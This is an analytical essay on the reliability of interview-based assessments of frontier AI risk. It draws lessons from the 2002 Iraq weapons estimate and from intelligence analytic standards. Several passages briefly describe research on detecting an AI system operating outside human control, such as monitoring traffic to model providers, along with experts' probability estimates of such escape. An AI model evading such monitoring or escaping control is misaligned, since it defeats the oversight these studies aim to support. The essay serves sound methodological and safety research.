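# How reliable are rapid expert-interview assessments of frontier AI risk?

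## What a rapid expert-interview assessment is and how to judge its accuracy

A rapid expert-interview assessment is a study based mainly on interviews with experts and finished in weeks or a few months. Governments, funders and research institutes use this method when a subject moves faster than its published literature. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is an obvious candidate. People at a handful of companies and government agencies hold much of the knowledge about these systems, and an hour-long interview can bring out what they haven't had the time or permission to publish. Gladstone AI's reports on frontier AI drew on such interviews, as did several studies from 2026.

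Many of these assessments are scoping studies, early work meant to identify which risks and questions deserve closer attention, not to settle them. Executive summaries tend to make this limited purpose less clear. The accuracy of an assessment is also hard to judge because a typical write-up mixes claims that could be true or false in quite different ways.

### From commission to findings

In a typical rapid expert-interview assessment, a sponsor or research team first settles on a question and a deadline. The researchers then list people to approach, mostly from their own contacts and their contacts' contacts. They interview those who accept for 30 to 60 minutes, usually by video, using a semi-structured guide (a set list of topics, with freedom to follow up). They take notes, look for recurring points, which they call themes, and report these as findings.

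The first stage can involve few interviews and little formal analysis. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems for developers and governments, worked with the research institute RAND to draw up a ranked agenda for the whole field of AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers invited 30 people to scoping interviews and spoke to five: an American official, a British official, one person from industry and two from nonprofits. The calls lasted about an hour and nobody recorded them, but the researchers took notes during and just after each one. They did no formal coding (labelling passages by topic so they can be compared across interviews). Instead, two researchers read through the notes for recurring ideas, which contributed to a preliminary list of 60 possible projects.

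Gekker and colleagues state that these interviews were for scoping, not representative sampling, so this approach is not improper. A workshop of 14 experts then added to the list and scored it for importance, and seven more people estimated the effort each project would take. But with so few raters, one person can move a project several places in the ranking. Workshop participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. With ten people scoring, one person's move from 4 to 5 raises a project's average by nine points. The most important project scored 46.9 and the tenth scored 35.2. Nine more points would have moved the tenth project to fourth place.

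Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, relied more heavily on interviews, which they call the empirical core of their research. They asked whether open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from publicly available information, could detect an AI system operating outside human control. A small team with other jobs did the work in twelve weeks. They interviewed 14 practitioners, from AI security engineers to human rights investigators, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not disclose who said it. They used AI tools to help transcribe the interviews and sort the material into themes, but made the analytical judgements themselves.

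In this study, one interviewee's remark became a key finding. The chapter on infrastructure draws on four interviews, and in one of them a cybersecurity director described monitoring traffic to the providers that run frontier models as "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." Elsewhere, the chapter attributes this judgement to "the expert interviews", and the executive summary lists it among the key findings without attribution. The director may well be right, since an agent that depends on a frontier model has to send its reasoning through a small number of cloud providers. But another interviewee for the same chapter thought it futile to try to tell agents from humans by their technical traces, and Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of this kind of monitoring as medium.

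### What an interview can support

An assessment may claim that a risk pathway exists, that a view is common among experts, or that an event has a given probability, and each type of claim needs different evidence.

One good informant can be enough to identify a possible pathway to harm. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that people who work with useful AI agents review the output less and less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. This could lead to harm even if no AI system evades oversight. The interview suggests a mechanism and where to look for evidence of it. Hearing the same account from twelve interviewees would add little, but evidence from outside the interviews would help, such as incident records or an experiment on how carefully people check an agent's work after a month with it. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) mostly limit themselves to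 describing pathways in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. They spoke to 18 senior figures in security, economics and science, set out pathways by which AI could alter relations between states, listed the technical uncertainties along each, and avoided predictions about timelines.

The reliability of a claim that a view is common depends heavily on how many people were interviewed and how the researchers found them. Suppose 10 of 14 interviewees endorse a view. If they were a random draw from their profession, a standard 95 per cent interval for the share of the profession that agrees would run from about 45 to 88 per cent. With 79 of 111, nearly the same proportion, it would run from about 62 to 79 per cent. Interviewees found through the researchers' contacts are not a random draw, so the true uncertainty is wider. Counts from semi-structured interviews are also hard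 to interpret because someone who never mentioned a point may not have been asked about it. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, a guide for journal editors and reviewers, argues that counts from interview data can mislead and that such studies do not aim at statistical generalisation.

A survey is better for measuring how common a view is. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) collected questionnaires from 111 security practitioners between April and July 2026, and 72 per cent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to US national security. Fourteen interviews could not produce such a figure, but this one describes only the people who answered, 87 per cent of whom had served in the US government or still did.

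A probability estimate also needs an event defined tightly enough that people will later agree whether it happened, a date, a number from each expert, and some reason to believe the numbers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners for the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. These answers are good evidence of what the practitioners believe but much weaker evidence of the chance itself, because estimates that differ by a factor of five cannot all be close to it.

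Expert elicitation uses formal procedures to obtain and combine experts' probability estimates. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* combined reviews of existing methods with controlled experiments and found that, even for these formal procedures, recommendations on almost every choice of method lacked empirical evidence. It still favours some practices, such as asking about quantities that the expert might observe directly. An outcome like "AI operates outside human control" does not fit that description well, and the fit is even worse when an interviewee's answer is recorded as "quite likely" rather than as a probability.

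### Saturation, and what it leaves out

Researchers who work with interviews decide they have done enough when they reach saturation, the point where further interviews yield no new themes. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 as part of a method for building theories out of texts, and it has become the most common justification for sample size.

*Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) reviewed 23 articles that tested when saturation is reached. In those that used real interviews, it mostly took 9 to 17. Of the 22 datasets analysed, 18 covered a homogeneous group, such as patients with the same illness, and 14 of the 16 articles behind them concerned health. More varied material took more interviews. In a study of water problems in four countries, themes that cut across the countries needed 20 to 40. In research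 on why patients stay in HIV care, 9 interviews brought up 91 per cent of the topics, but understanding what those topics meant to people took 16 to 24. Frontier AI assessments tend to have broad questions and mixed samples. The 14 people interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* came from half a dozen lines of work, and one chapter relied on only four of them. Its sample size is within the 9 to 17 range, but for these reasons the range supports it less than it seems to.

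Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, reanalysed five health studies of 30 to 70 interviews each. Ninety per cent of the codes (the analysts' topic labels) had appeared after 15 to 23 interviews. New codes kept appearing until the last interview or close to it, and between 44 and 64 per cent of these late codes, depending on the study, came up in only one interview. The 90 per cent is a share of the codes each study eventually found, so no one knows what another 50 interviews would have added. Squire and colleagues reasonably conclude that further interviews bring diminishing returns. That is probably right for a study of how patients read a drug label, but in a risk assessment, a point that only one person raises may be the one that matters.

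If one expert in ten knows of a particular danger and the researchers choose interviewees at random, there is a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of five interviewees knows of it. With 14 interviewees, the chance is 77 per cent.

A team can at least make its claim of saturation checkable by deciding in advance when to stop. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule under which researchers fix an initial batch of, say, ten interviews, then continue until a set number more, say three, add nothing new. The practice seems to be rare. Hennink and Kaiser describe several reviews of studies in which researchers claimed saturation without explaining how they had established it.

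Saturation doesn't show that the interviewees are right. If someone had asked fifteen European astronomers in 1500 whether the sun circles the earth, the answers would have saturated almost at once and been wrong. Saturation measures repetition, and people repeat one another when they have read the same papers, sat in the same meetings or worked for the same employers. A narrowly recruited sample therefore tends to saturate soonest, even though it deserves the least trust.

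### Scoring a probability

For probabilities there is a real test of accuracy, provided somebody wrote the numbers down. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 70 per cent, about 70 per cent happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better:

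Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome. Suppose three assessors each give probabilities for the same five events. A year later, the first two events have happened and the other three have not.

| Event | Outcome | Assessor A | Squared gap | Assessor B | Squared gap | Assessor C | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
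| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.112** | | **0.240** | | **0.298** |

Assessor A has the best score. Answering 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25. Assessor B said 40 per cent every time and two of the five events happened, so B's calibration is perfect, but B's forecasts don't help anyone decide which risk to work on because they are all the same. Assessor C has perfect discrimination, having rated both events that happened as more likely than the three that did not, but scored worst because C rated every event as likely. A funder choosing which risks to study first should still prefer C to B, though a minister deciding how much to spend on any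 one risk should be wary of C's numbers.

The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were. For B, this is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. For C, it is 0.298 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.298, a worse score than B's because C's calibration error exceeds the discrimination it earned for ranking the events correctly.

Five forecasts are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a forecaster, and a single forecast is even less informative. Take the ten-year question about AI outside human control. If the event happens, a respondent who said 15 per cent scores 0.72 and one who said 75 per cent scores 0.06. If it does not, they score 0.02 and 0.56. One outcome cannot separate judgement from luck, and it is known only after the decisions that the assessment was meant to inform. The practical substitute is a record of the same person's forecasts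 on questions that resolve sooner. Most interview assessments include no such record, and many contain no probabilities to score.

### Where the errors enter

Source bias is error that comes from whom the researchers asked, what those people could know and what they stood to gain. It begins at recruitment. Twenty-five of the 30 people whom Gekker and colleagues invited gave no scoping interview, and what they would have added is unknown. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample reflects the communities most accessible to them. The pool of prominent experts is also small. Pruet and colleagues thank Jason Matheny, RAND's president, as an interviewee, and Gekker and colleagues also thank him. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, spoke to Pruet and colleagues and co-wrote the foreword to the survey of practitioners. Consulting well-informed people twice is reasonable, but a reader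 who treats the three documents as wholly independent may count some people's views more than once.

Experts' stakes in the result are harder to assess than their access. One of the 18 people who spoke to OpenAI's researchers was OpenAI's own chief economist. Readers can allow for his stake because the paper names him, but they can't do so when the Chatham House Rule keeps participants anonymous. A study's authors can have stakes too. In the Irregular and RAND agenda, two of the three highest scores for cost-effectiveness went to protocols for auditing AI companies and to specifications for security red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and Irregular sells both kinds of service. Gekker and colleagues disclose this at length, and RAND asked its peer reviewers to look for features of the method that could favour the authors' interests. Outside experts also supplied the importance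 and effort scores, so the ranking is not evidence that the authors skewed the results, though researchers from the two organisations wrote the initial list. Participants themselves can sometimes see that the choice of experts affected the result. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, acknowledges that the combination and type of experts "most certainly" affected its outcome.

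Anchoring, the pull of a first number or framing on later judgements, enters through the interview guide and anything the researchers show people beforehand. Participants in the Irregular and RAND workshop received the list of 60 projects in advance. They then brainstormed additions, and after the researchers merged duplicates the list had 68. We can't tell from this design whether the first 60 covered the field well or whether the 14 experts would have written a rather different list from a blank page. Bollinger and colleagues used interviews partly to test a framework they had already drafted, which invites corrections to the framework more than alternatives to it. They received some substantial corrections, including a physical layer of evidence, such as satellite images of data-centre construction, that the draft had left out.

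Groupthink occurs when members of a group converge on a shared view because they do not voice or seek dissent. Separate interviews keep interviewees from influencing one another, which is an advantage over a panel discussion, but the risk returns whenever people confer. At the workshop, participants rated each project on their own before discussing their reasons, and the experts who estimated effort did so in individual sessions, with scores that only the research team could see. Delphi studies use anonymous rounds for the same purpose. In the last step, a few colleagues who chose the question, wrote the guide and heard the answers decide together which remarks amount to a theme, usually without any such protection.

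## The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons

Official explanations of why American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons in October 2002 include source bias, anchoring and groupthink. A small staff put the agencies' estimate together in three weeks, and its most alarming new claim depended on what one man had told his interviewers. The agencies also had satellite images, intercepted messages and years of reports from United Nations inspectors, so the estimate was not an interview study. The case is useful because we now know what weapons Iraq had. Inspectors searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, and two official inquiries then worked out where the agencies had gone wrong.

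The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people and on tens of thousands of pages of documents. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush set up, reported in 2005. Its chapter on Iraq, the *Case Study*, describes in particular detail how the agencies handled their informants.

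### Three weeks in September

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' joint and most authoritative written judgement on a question. Officials told the Senate committee that an estimate typically takes three to six months to produce. On 9 September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, Senator Richard Durbin asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Three other senators sent similar requests over the next eight days. The agencies had never written an estimate devoted to the subject, and their last full joint assessment dated from December 2000.

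Work on the estimate began by 12 September. To save time, the officers in charge took text from existing papers. They circulated a draft on 23 September, met analysts from the agencies for one day on 25 September and sent out a second draft the next day. The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on 1 October, and it was printed that day. The officers skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces these estimates, told the committee that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus" because nobody held different views. Yet specialists at the Department of Energy already disagreed with the CIA about a central piece of the nuclear evidence.

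### The judgements and the findings

*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) states in its opening lines that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." The agencies also listed their confidence in some of their judgements, and Congressman King later put the list into the Congressional Record (*Key Judgments*, 2003). The table compares the main judgements with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the invasion.

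| Subject | Judgement in October 2002 | Stated confidence | Finding after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Iraq has them, probably 100 to 500 metric tons, and has resumed production | High that it has them | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Biological weapons | Iraq has them, and has mobile plants to make more | High that it has them | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, with no evidence of mobile plants |
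| Nuclear weapons | Iraq is rebuilding its programme and is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991 |
| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed UN range limits | High | Correct |

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for these judgements because "high confidence" had no numerical meaning. The agencies also judged with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes. On that view, one would expect a search to fail even if the weapons existed.

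The estimate did contain doubts. The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme, and Air Force intelligence dissented on the purpose of Iraq's drones. But some warnings came late. The agencies stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before writing, on page 13, that they knew even less about the current programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War.

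### Curveball, and how one source became several

The claim about mobile biological weapons plants came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and shared the results with the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that gathered information from people. The service circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they only passed the reports on, and that deciding whether to believe him was the analysts' job.

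The analysts could tell that his story was detailed, consistent and technically feasible, but they had no good way to judge whether he had seen what he described. The Germans refused to let Americans question him, saying at various times that he would not speak to Americans and that he spoke no English. An American official who met him in May 2000, for a medical check on part of his story, noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. In 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile plants supposedly took. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellite surveillance.

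US intelligence agencies stated the claim about Iraq's mobile biological weapons plants more firmly in successive papers. In December 2000, they attributed it to "credible reporting from a single source" and said they could not confirm production. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In October 2002, the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed biological weapons, and they attributed the claim about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources".

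There were four such sources, and three had provided one report each. One, another asylum seeker, withdrew his account in 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group. The Defense HUMINT Service declared him a fabricator in May 2002 and issued a warning about him, but it did not recall his report, so analysts had to remember the warning. Within two months of the warning, they were using his report again.

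Several independent reports should raise a reader's confidence much more than several reports from one source. Suppose someone starts at even odds that the plants exist, and a report like Curveball's is three times as likely if they exist as if they don't. One report raises the probability to 75 per cent. Three independent reports raise it to 96 per cent, since the odds become 27 to 1. Three reports that all go back to one man should leave it near 75 per cent. But analysts reading CIA reports at the time often couldn't tell whether a series came from one informant or several.

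The same thing happened between countries. Several intelligence services received Curveball's information, and services often exchanged conclusions without identifying their sources. This can lead to circular reporting, in which one service takes another's agreement as confirmation when both have relied on the same informant. The WMD Commission thought such sharing was one reason why Western services seemed unanimous about Iraq. Curveball's reports also affected judgements on subjects they did not cover. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq had little of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons moved them back, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

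Some people doubted Curveball, but they didn't know how much depended on him. In the autumn of 2002, a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. His staff argued against relying on Curveball at a heated meeting in December, and lost to an analyst who knew the case better. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used Curveball's claims at the UN in February 2003 without having heard of the doubts.

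*The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005), a newspaper investigation, reports that German officials said they had warned the Americans that Curveball's information was "not proven". By then the officials had reason to distance themselves from it, and their service had officially stood by it before the war. Investigators in Iraq later learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and was abroad in 1998, the year he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident at a weapons plant. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. It suspected that he had wanted asylum.

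Interviewers rarely encounter a fabricator like Curveball, but two of their interviewees have often heard about an incident from the same colleague. Asking each person how they know is the simplest way to avoid treating one account as two independent ones.

### Old judgements in new text

The Senate committee used the term "layering" for building an assessment mainly on earlier judgements without carrying forward their uncertainty. The judgement about Iraq's chemical stockpile is an example. Satellite images showed a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with chemical or biological weapons. The analysts judged that Iraq might be moving chemical munitions in the spring of 2002, largely because of the trucks. They then relied largely on that supposed movement to judge that Iraq had resumed production and had added much of its stockpile within the past year. Readers of the estimate could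 not see how much depended on the trucks. After the war, image analysts concluded that the traffic was probably ordinary maintenance and supply.

If each of three inferences in such a chain is 80 per cent likely given the one before, the probability that all three are true is only 51 per cent (0.8³). Other evidence could have made up for this, but the agencies admitted to having "little specific information" on the stockpile. Some of the apparent increase in activity may simply have reflected an increase in satellite pictures. Coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know how much it had grown.

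The agencies were anchored to the assumption that Iraq had a stockpile, not to a figure for its size. Earlier assessments had put it at 10 to 100 tons, and the 2002 figure was far higher. The assumption dated from 1991, when the agencies discovered that Iraq had hidden its nuclear programme and that they had badly underestimated it. The WMD Commission considered it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq was still hiding weapons, but criticised analysts for later demanding proof that Iraq had none.

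Reusing old text made the assumption harder to challenge. One CIA analyst told the Senate committee that he and his colleagues "couldn't argue with what was said" because they had written it themselves in earlier papers. In August 2003, with the weapons still missing, Tenet defended the estimate partly by saying it was consistent with many years of earlier judgements (*Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 2003). But many of the later judgements relied on the earlier ones, which made their consistency less reassuring than if analysts had reached each one afresh.

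### Whether it was groupthink

The Senate committee concluded that analysts, collectors and managers all presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It called this "group think". Collectors who worked with informants were told to find out about the weapons, but never to find out whether Iraq had any. Officers tended to assume that informants who denied that the programmes existed were lying or ignorant. No one used the agencies' own procedures for challenging a consensus, such as red teams, which are groups assigned to argue the opposing case. The CIA did ask contractors to examine aluminium tubes that it thought Iraq wanted for enriching uranium, but it gave them only its own information and they finished in a day.

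The WMD Commission added that in twelve years the agencies had not produced a single paper on whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region said the idea would have been very hard to publish, even as a red-team exercise. Findings like these helped spread structured analytic techniques through the agencies.

The political scientist Robert Jervis disputes much of this diagnosis. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2011) accepts that the agencies failed and were far too certain. But he argues that, on the evidence they held, it was more reasonable to infer that Iraq had weapons than to accept the alternatives. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors while sanctions damaged his country, which made little sense if he had nothing to hide. Jervis thinks better analysis would have made the agencies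 less confident but would not have reversed their conclusion. He also thinks groupthink is the wrong term, because Janis was describing small, close-knit groups, whereas the people who believed Iraq had weapons were spread across many agencies and countries, and most of them never met.

The dissents test the first claim, because the dissenters had much of the same evidence. On the nuclear programme, the State Department's bureau found the evidence inadequate. It also accepted the Energy Department's view that the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium, and thought Iraq probably wanted them for artillery rockets. So the majority's conclusion was not the only reasonable one. However, no agency recorded a dissent in the key judgements from the statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Saddam's own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that he had none.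 Jervis's defence is therefore much stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones.

Even there, it defends the belief but not the stated confidence. Before Curveball, the agencies had judged only that Iraq could have biological weapons. An aide to the CIA's deputy director said that without Curveball they had one other human source "but not much more". If "high confidence" meant 90 per cent and a more careful reading of the evidence would have given 60, both forecasts would favour the wrong answer, but the squared error would be 0.81 for the first and 0.36 for the second. A 60 per cent judgement would also have given officials more reason to take notice when UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active programmes.

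The evidence on pressure to conform is mixed. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said that managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus. An Energy Department analyst admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. But in a staff survey of April 2004, 17 per cent of the centre's analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytical directorate. Most of the Senate committee's examples involve people who shared an assumption and failed to test it, which can happen without anyone suppressing a doubt, so Jervis seems right about the label. The difference matters because anonymous voting can reveal only doubts that people already have.

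Some critics think the inquiries and Jervis were too lenient on politicians. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) treats the sudden change from earlier assessments as a sign, though not proof, of undue influence. The Duck of Minerva blog post *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* objects to Jervis's blaming the intelligence agencies. Both inquiries looked for evidence that political pressure had changed a judgement and found none, though they had to rely heavily on what analysts said about themselves. The WMD Commission did find that the approach of war pushed analysts towards worst-case reasoning, and that analysts did not tell readers this.

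### How much haste explains

The deadline certainly harmed the estimate. In its chapter on *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the Senate committee quotes two CIA analysts who would have preferred to put "we assess" or "we judge" before the statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A State Department analyst disagreed with the majority about Iraq's drones but did not join the Air Force's dissent, and he said this was probably because the process moved so fast. An expert committee on nuclear intelligence might at least have clarified the dispute over the tubes, but it did not meet in the weeks before the agencies' single day of discussion.

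Most of the analysts nevertheless said that more time would not have changed their main conclusions, and both inquiries agreed. Their testimony deserves some weight because blaming the deadline would have been convenient. The dates are better evidence, because Curveball had been reporting since early 2000, analysts had explained away the wall in 2001, and the warning about the fabricator was more than four months old when the estimate was printed.

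The agencies also had more than five months between the estimate and the invasion, but they did not change their minds when new evidence came in. UN inspectors visited a vaccine institute that the agencies had listed as a site for making biological agents, and found no sign of weapons work. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. When international nuclear inspectors found that the tubes were consistent with Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets, the CIA rejected that finding too.

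Haste therefore seems to be why the estimate left out some qualifications and did not discuss disagreements more fully, but its main errors were already in the material it reused. Three more months would not help a research team much if it spent them rereading the same earlier reports.

### A 90-day review with its disagreements on show

An assessment written to a short deadline can still state its uncertainty. In May 2021, President Joe Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the origin of COVID-19. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a summary in August. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged, with low confidence, that the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an infected animal. One agency judged, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory-associated incident. Analysts at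 three others could not settle on either explanation. The agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

In the 2002 estimate, by contrast, the phrase "most agencies" concealed a disagreement about the evidence. The CIA and the Energy Department both concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But the CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes, which the Energy Department thought were for something else. The Energy Department relied on other evidence, which the CIA considered insufficient by itself.

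The comparison is limited. The 2021 review had ninety days, about four times as long as the Iraq team had, and no vote on war was pending. The agencies had also adopted analytic standards after the Iraq failure. The public summary did not name the agencies on each side, so readers could not consider which of them knew most about viruses or laboratories. The origin of the virus is still in dispute, so nobody can yet tell whether the 2021 review was more accurate, though it was more open about what the agencies didn't know. By January 2025 the Energy Department and the CIA had both moved from being undecided to favouring a laboratory origin with low confidence.

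## Analytic standards, and British cyber assessments of AI that use a probability yardstick

After the Iraq failure, American intelligence agencies adopted analytic standards, which are official rules on how an assessment must treat sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, first issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. A team that interviews AI experts doesn't have to follow these rules, but it could adopt nearly all of them with little effort. They make a report easier to check, but it is much less certain that they make it more accurate. Two British assessments of AI-assisted hacking contain judgements that nobody can check, even though each judgement comes with an official probability term.

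The current text of the directive is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments were administrative. One in 2022 changed the role of the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias, and another in 2023 made annual training compulsory. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 203 and its companion on sourcing, Directive 206, with a notice that the agencies' policies are under review. The Federation of American Scientists also lists a December 2024 supplement to Directive 206 on citing public and commercial information. No newer version of either directive seems to have appeared by late 2026.

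### The nine tradecraft standards

Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which would apply to an interview study roughly as follows.

| Standard | What ODNI asks of analysts | What it would mean in an interview study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Tell readers what each interviewee could know first-hand |
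| 2. Uncertainty | Give likelihood, confidence and the causes of uncertainty | Attach a probability to each forecast and explain its basis |
| 3. Assumptions | Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Keep what interviewees reported apart from what researchers inferred |
| 4. Alternatives | Assess plausible rival hypotheses | Give the best case against each main finding |
| 5. Relevance | Address the reader's needs and the implications | Connect the findings to a decision the sponsor faces |
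| 6. Argument | Put a clear main message first and acknowledge contrary information | Report which interviewees disagreed, and why |
| 7. Change | Explain how judgements differ from earlier ones | Compare the findings with previous assessments of the same risk |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements possible, including difficult ones | Make claims specific enough for someone to check later |
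| 9. Visuals | Use tables, charts and images where they clarify the message | Show in a table which kinds of expert supported which finding |

The third standard requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what would happen to their judgement if the assumption were wrong, and name signs that would change their minds.

Only the eighth standard concerns accuracy, and a reviewer can't apply it fully to a new report because the events it predicts haven't happened yet. ODNI asks for judgements clear enough to check later, but the directive doesn't require anyone to do the check. It also lets agencies apply the standards in a way that suits a product's "production timeline", so a rushed report can be held to a less demanding standard.

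### Likelihood, confidence and the yardstick

Likelihood is the probability that something happens. Confidence is how good the basis for that probability is, including the quantity and quality of the evidence and the analyst's understanding of the subject.

Suppose two analysts each put the chance of a cyber attack at 60 per cent. The first has records of 200 similar situations, 120 of which led to an attack, while the second knows of only five, three of which did. If one more case ends in an attack, the first analyst's figure becomes 121 out of 201, still about 60 per cent, while the second's becomes four out of six, or 67 per cent. The first analyst can therefore justify much higher confidence in the original estimate. An official who could wait for more evidence would have more reason to do so if relying on the second analyst.

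Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two. For example, analysts may not write "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely."

ODNI prescribes a probability yardstick, a table that ties words for likelihood to numerical ranges. Britain's intelligence profession has its own, with similar terms but considerably different ranges for some of them.

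| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
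| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, so analysts do not have to argue over whether something is 54 or 56 per cent likely. A British "realistic possibility" has no exact American equivalent, because an American analyst would have to write "unlikely" at 42 per cent and "roughly even chance" at 48 per cent.

### Describing and grading sources

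Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered note wherever a judgement depends on a source. The note should point to the most original source available, which makes it harder to mistake one informant for several. Analysts also write source descriptors, which briefly describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as access, expertise, motivation and possible bias. ODNI strongly encourages them to add a source summary statement covering the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses, where they conflict, and which matter most to the main judgements.

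An interview study can describe its sources without naming them. A description such as "a security engineer at a frontier AI company, describing incidents she handled herself" gives readers a good deal of information and is compatible with the Chatham House Rule, provided the group is large enough that she can't be identified. In the study by Bollinger and colleagues, a source summary would have shown that the key finding about monitoring AI traffic came from one interviewee.

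The directive also requires an agency that can't fully source a product during a crisis to reissue it with its sources within 30 days. Analysts who rely on something ephemeral, such as a phone conversation, must keep a record of it for at least a year. But ODNI removes sourcing information from products intended for the public, so outside readers don't see what would best help them decide how much to believe.

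Neither directive grades sources with letters or numbers, but many military and police organisations do, using a scheme known as the Admiralty or NATO system. A letter from A (reliable) to E (unreliable) rates the source's record, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) rates the particular piece of information. F and 6 mean that the assessor can't judge. The two grades are separate because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. For example, a safety researcher at an AI company might deserve a B, with a 2 for an account of her own team's tests and a 4 for a story about a rival company's tests.

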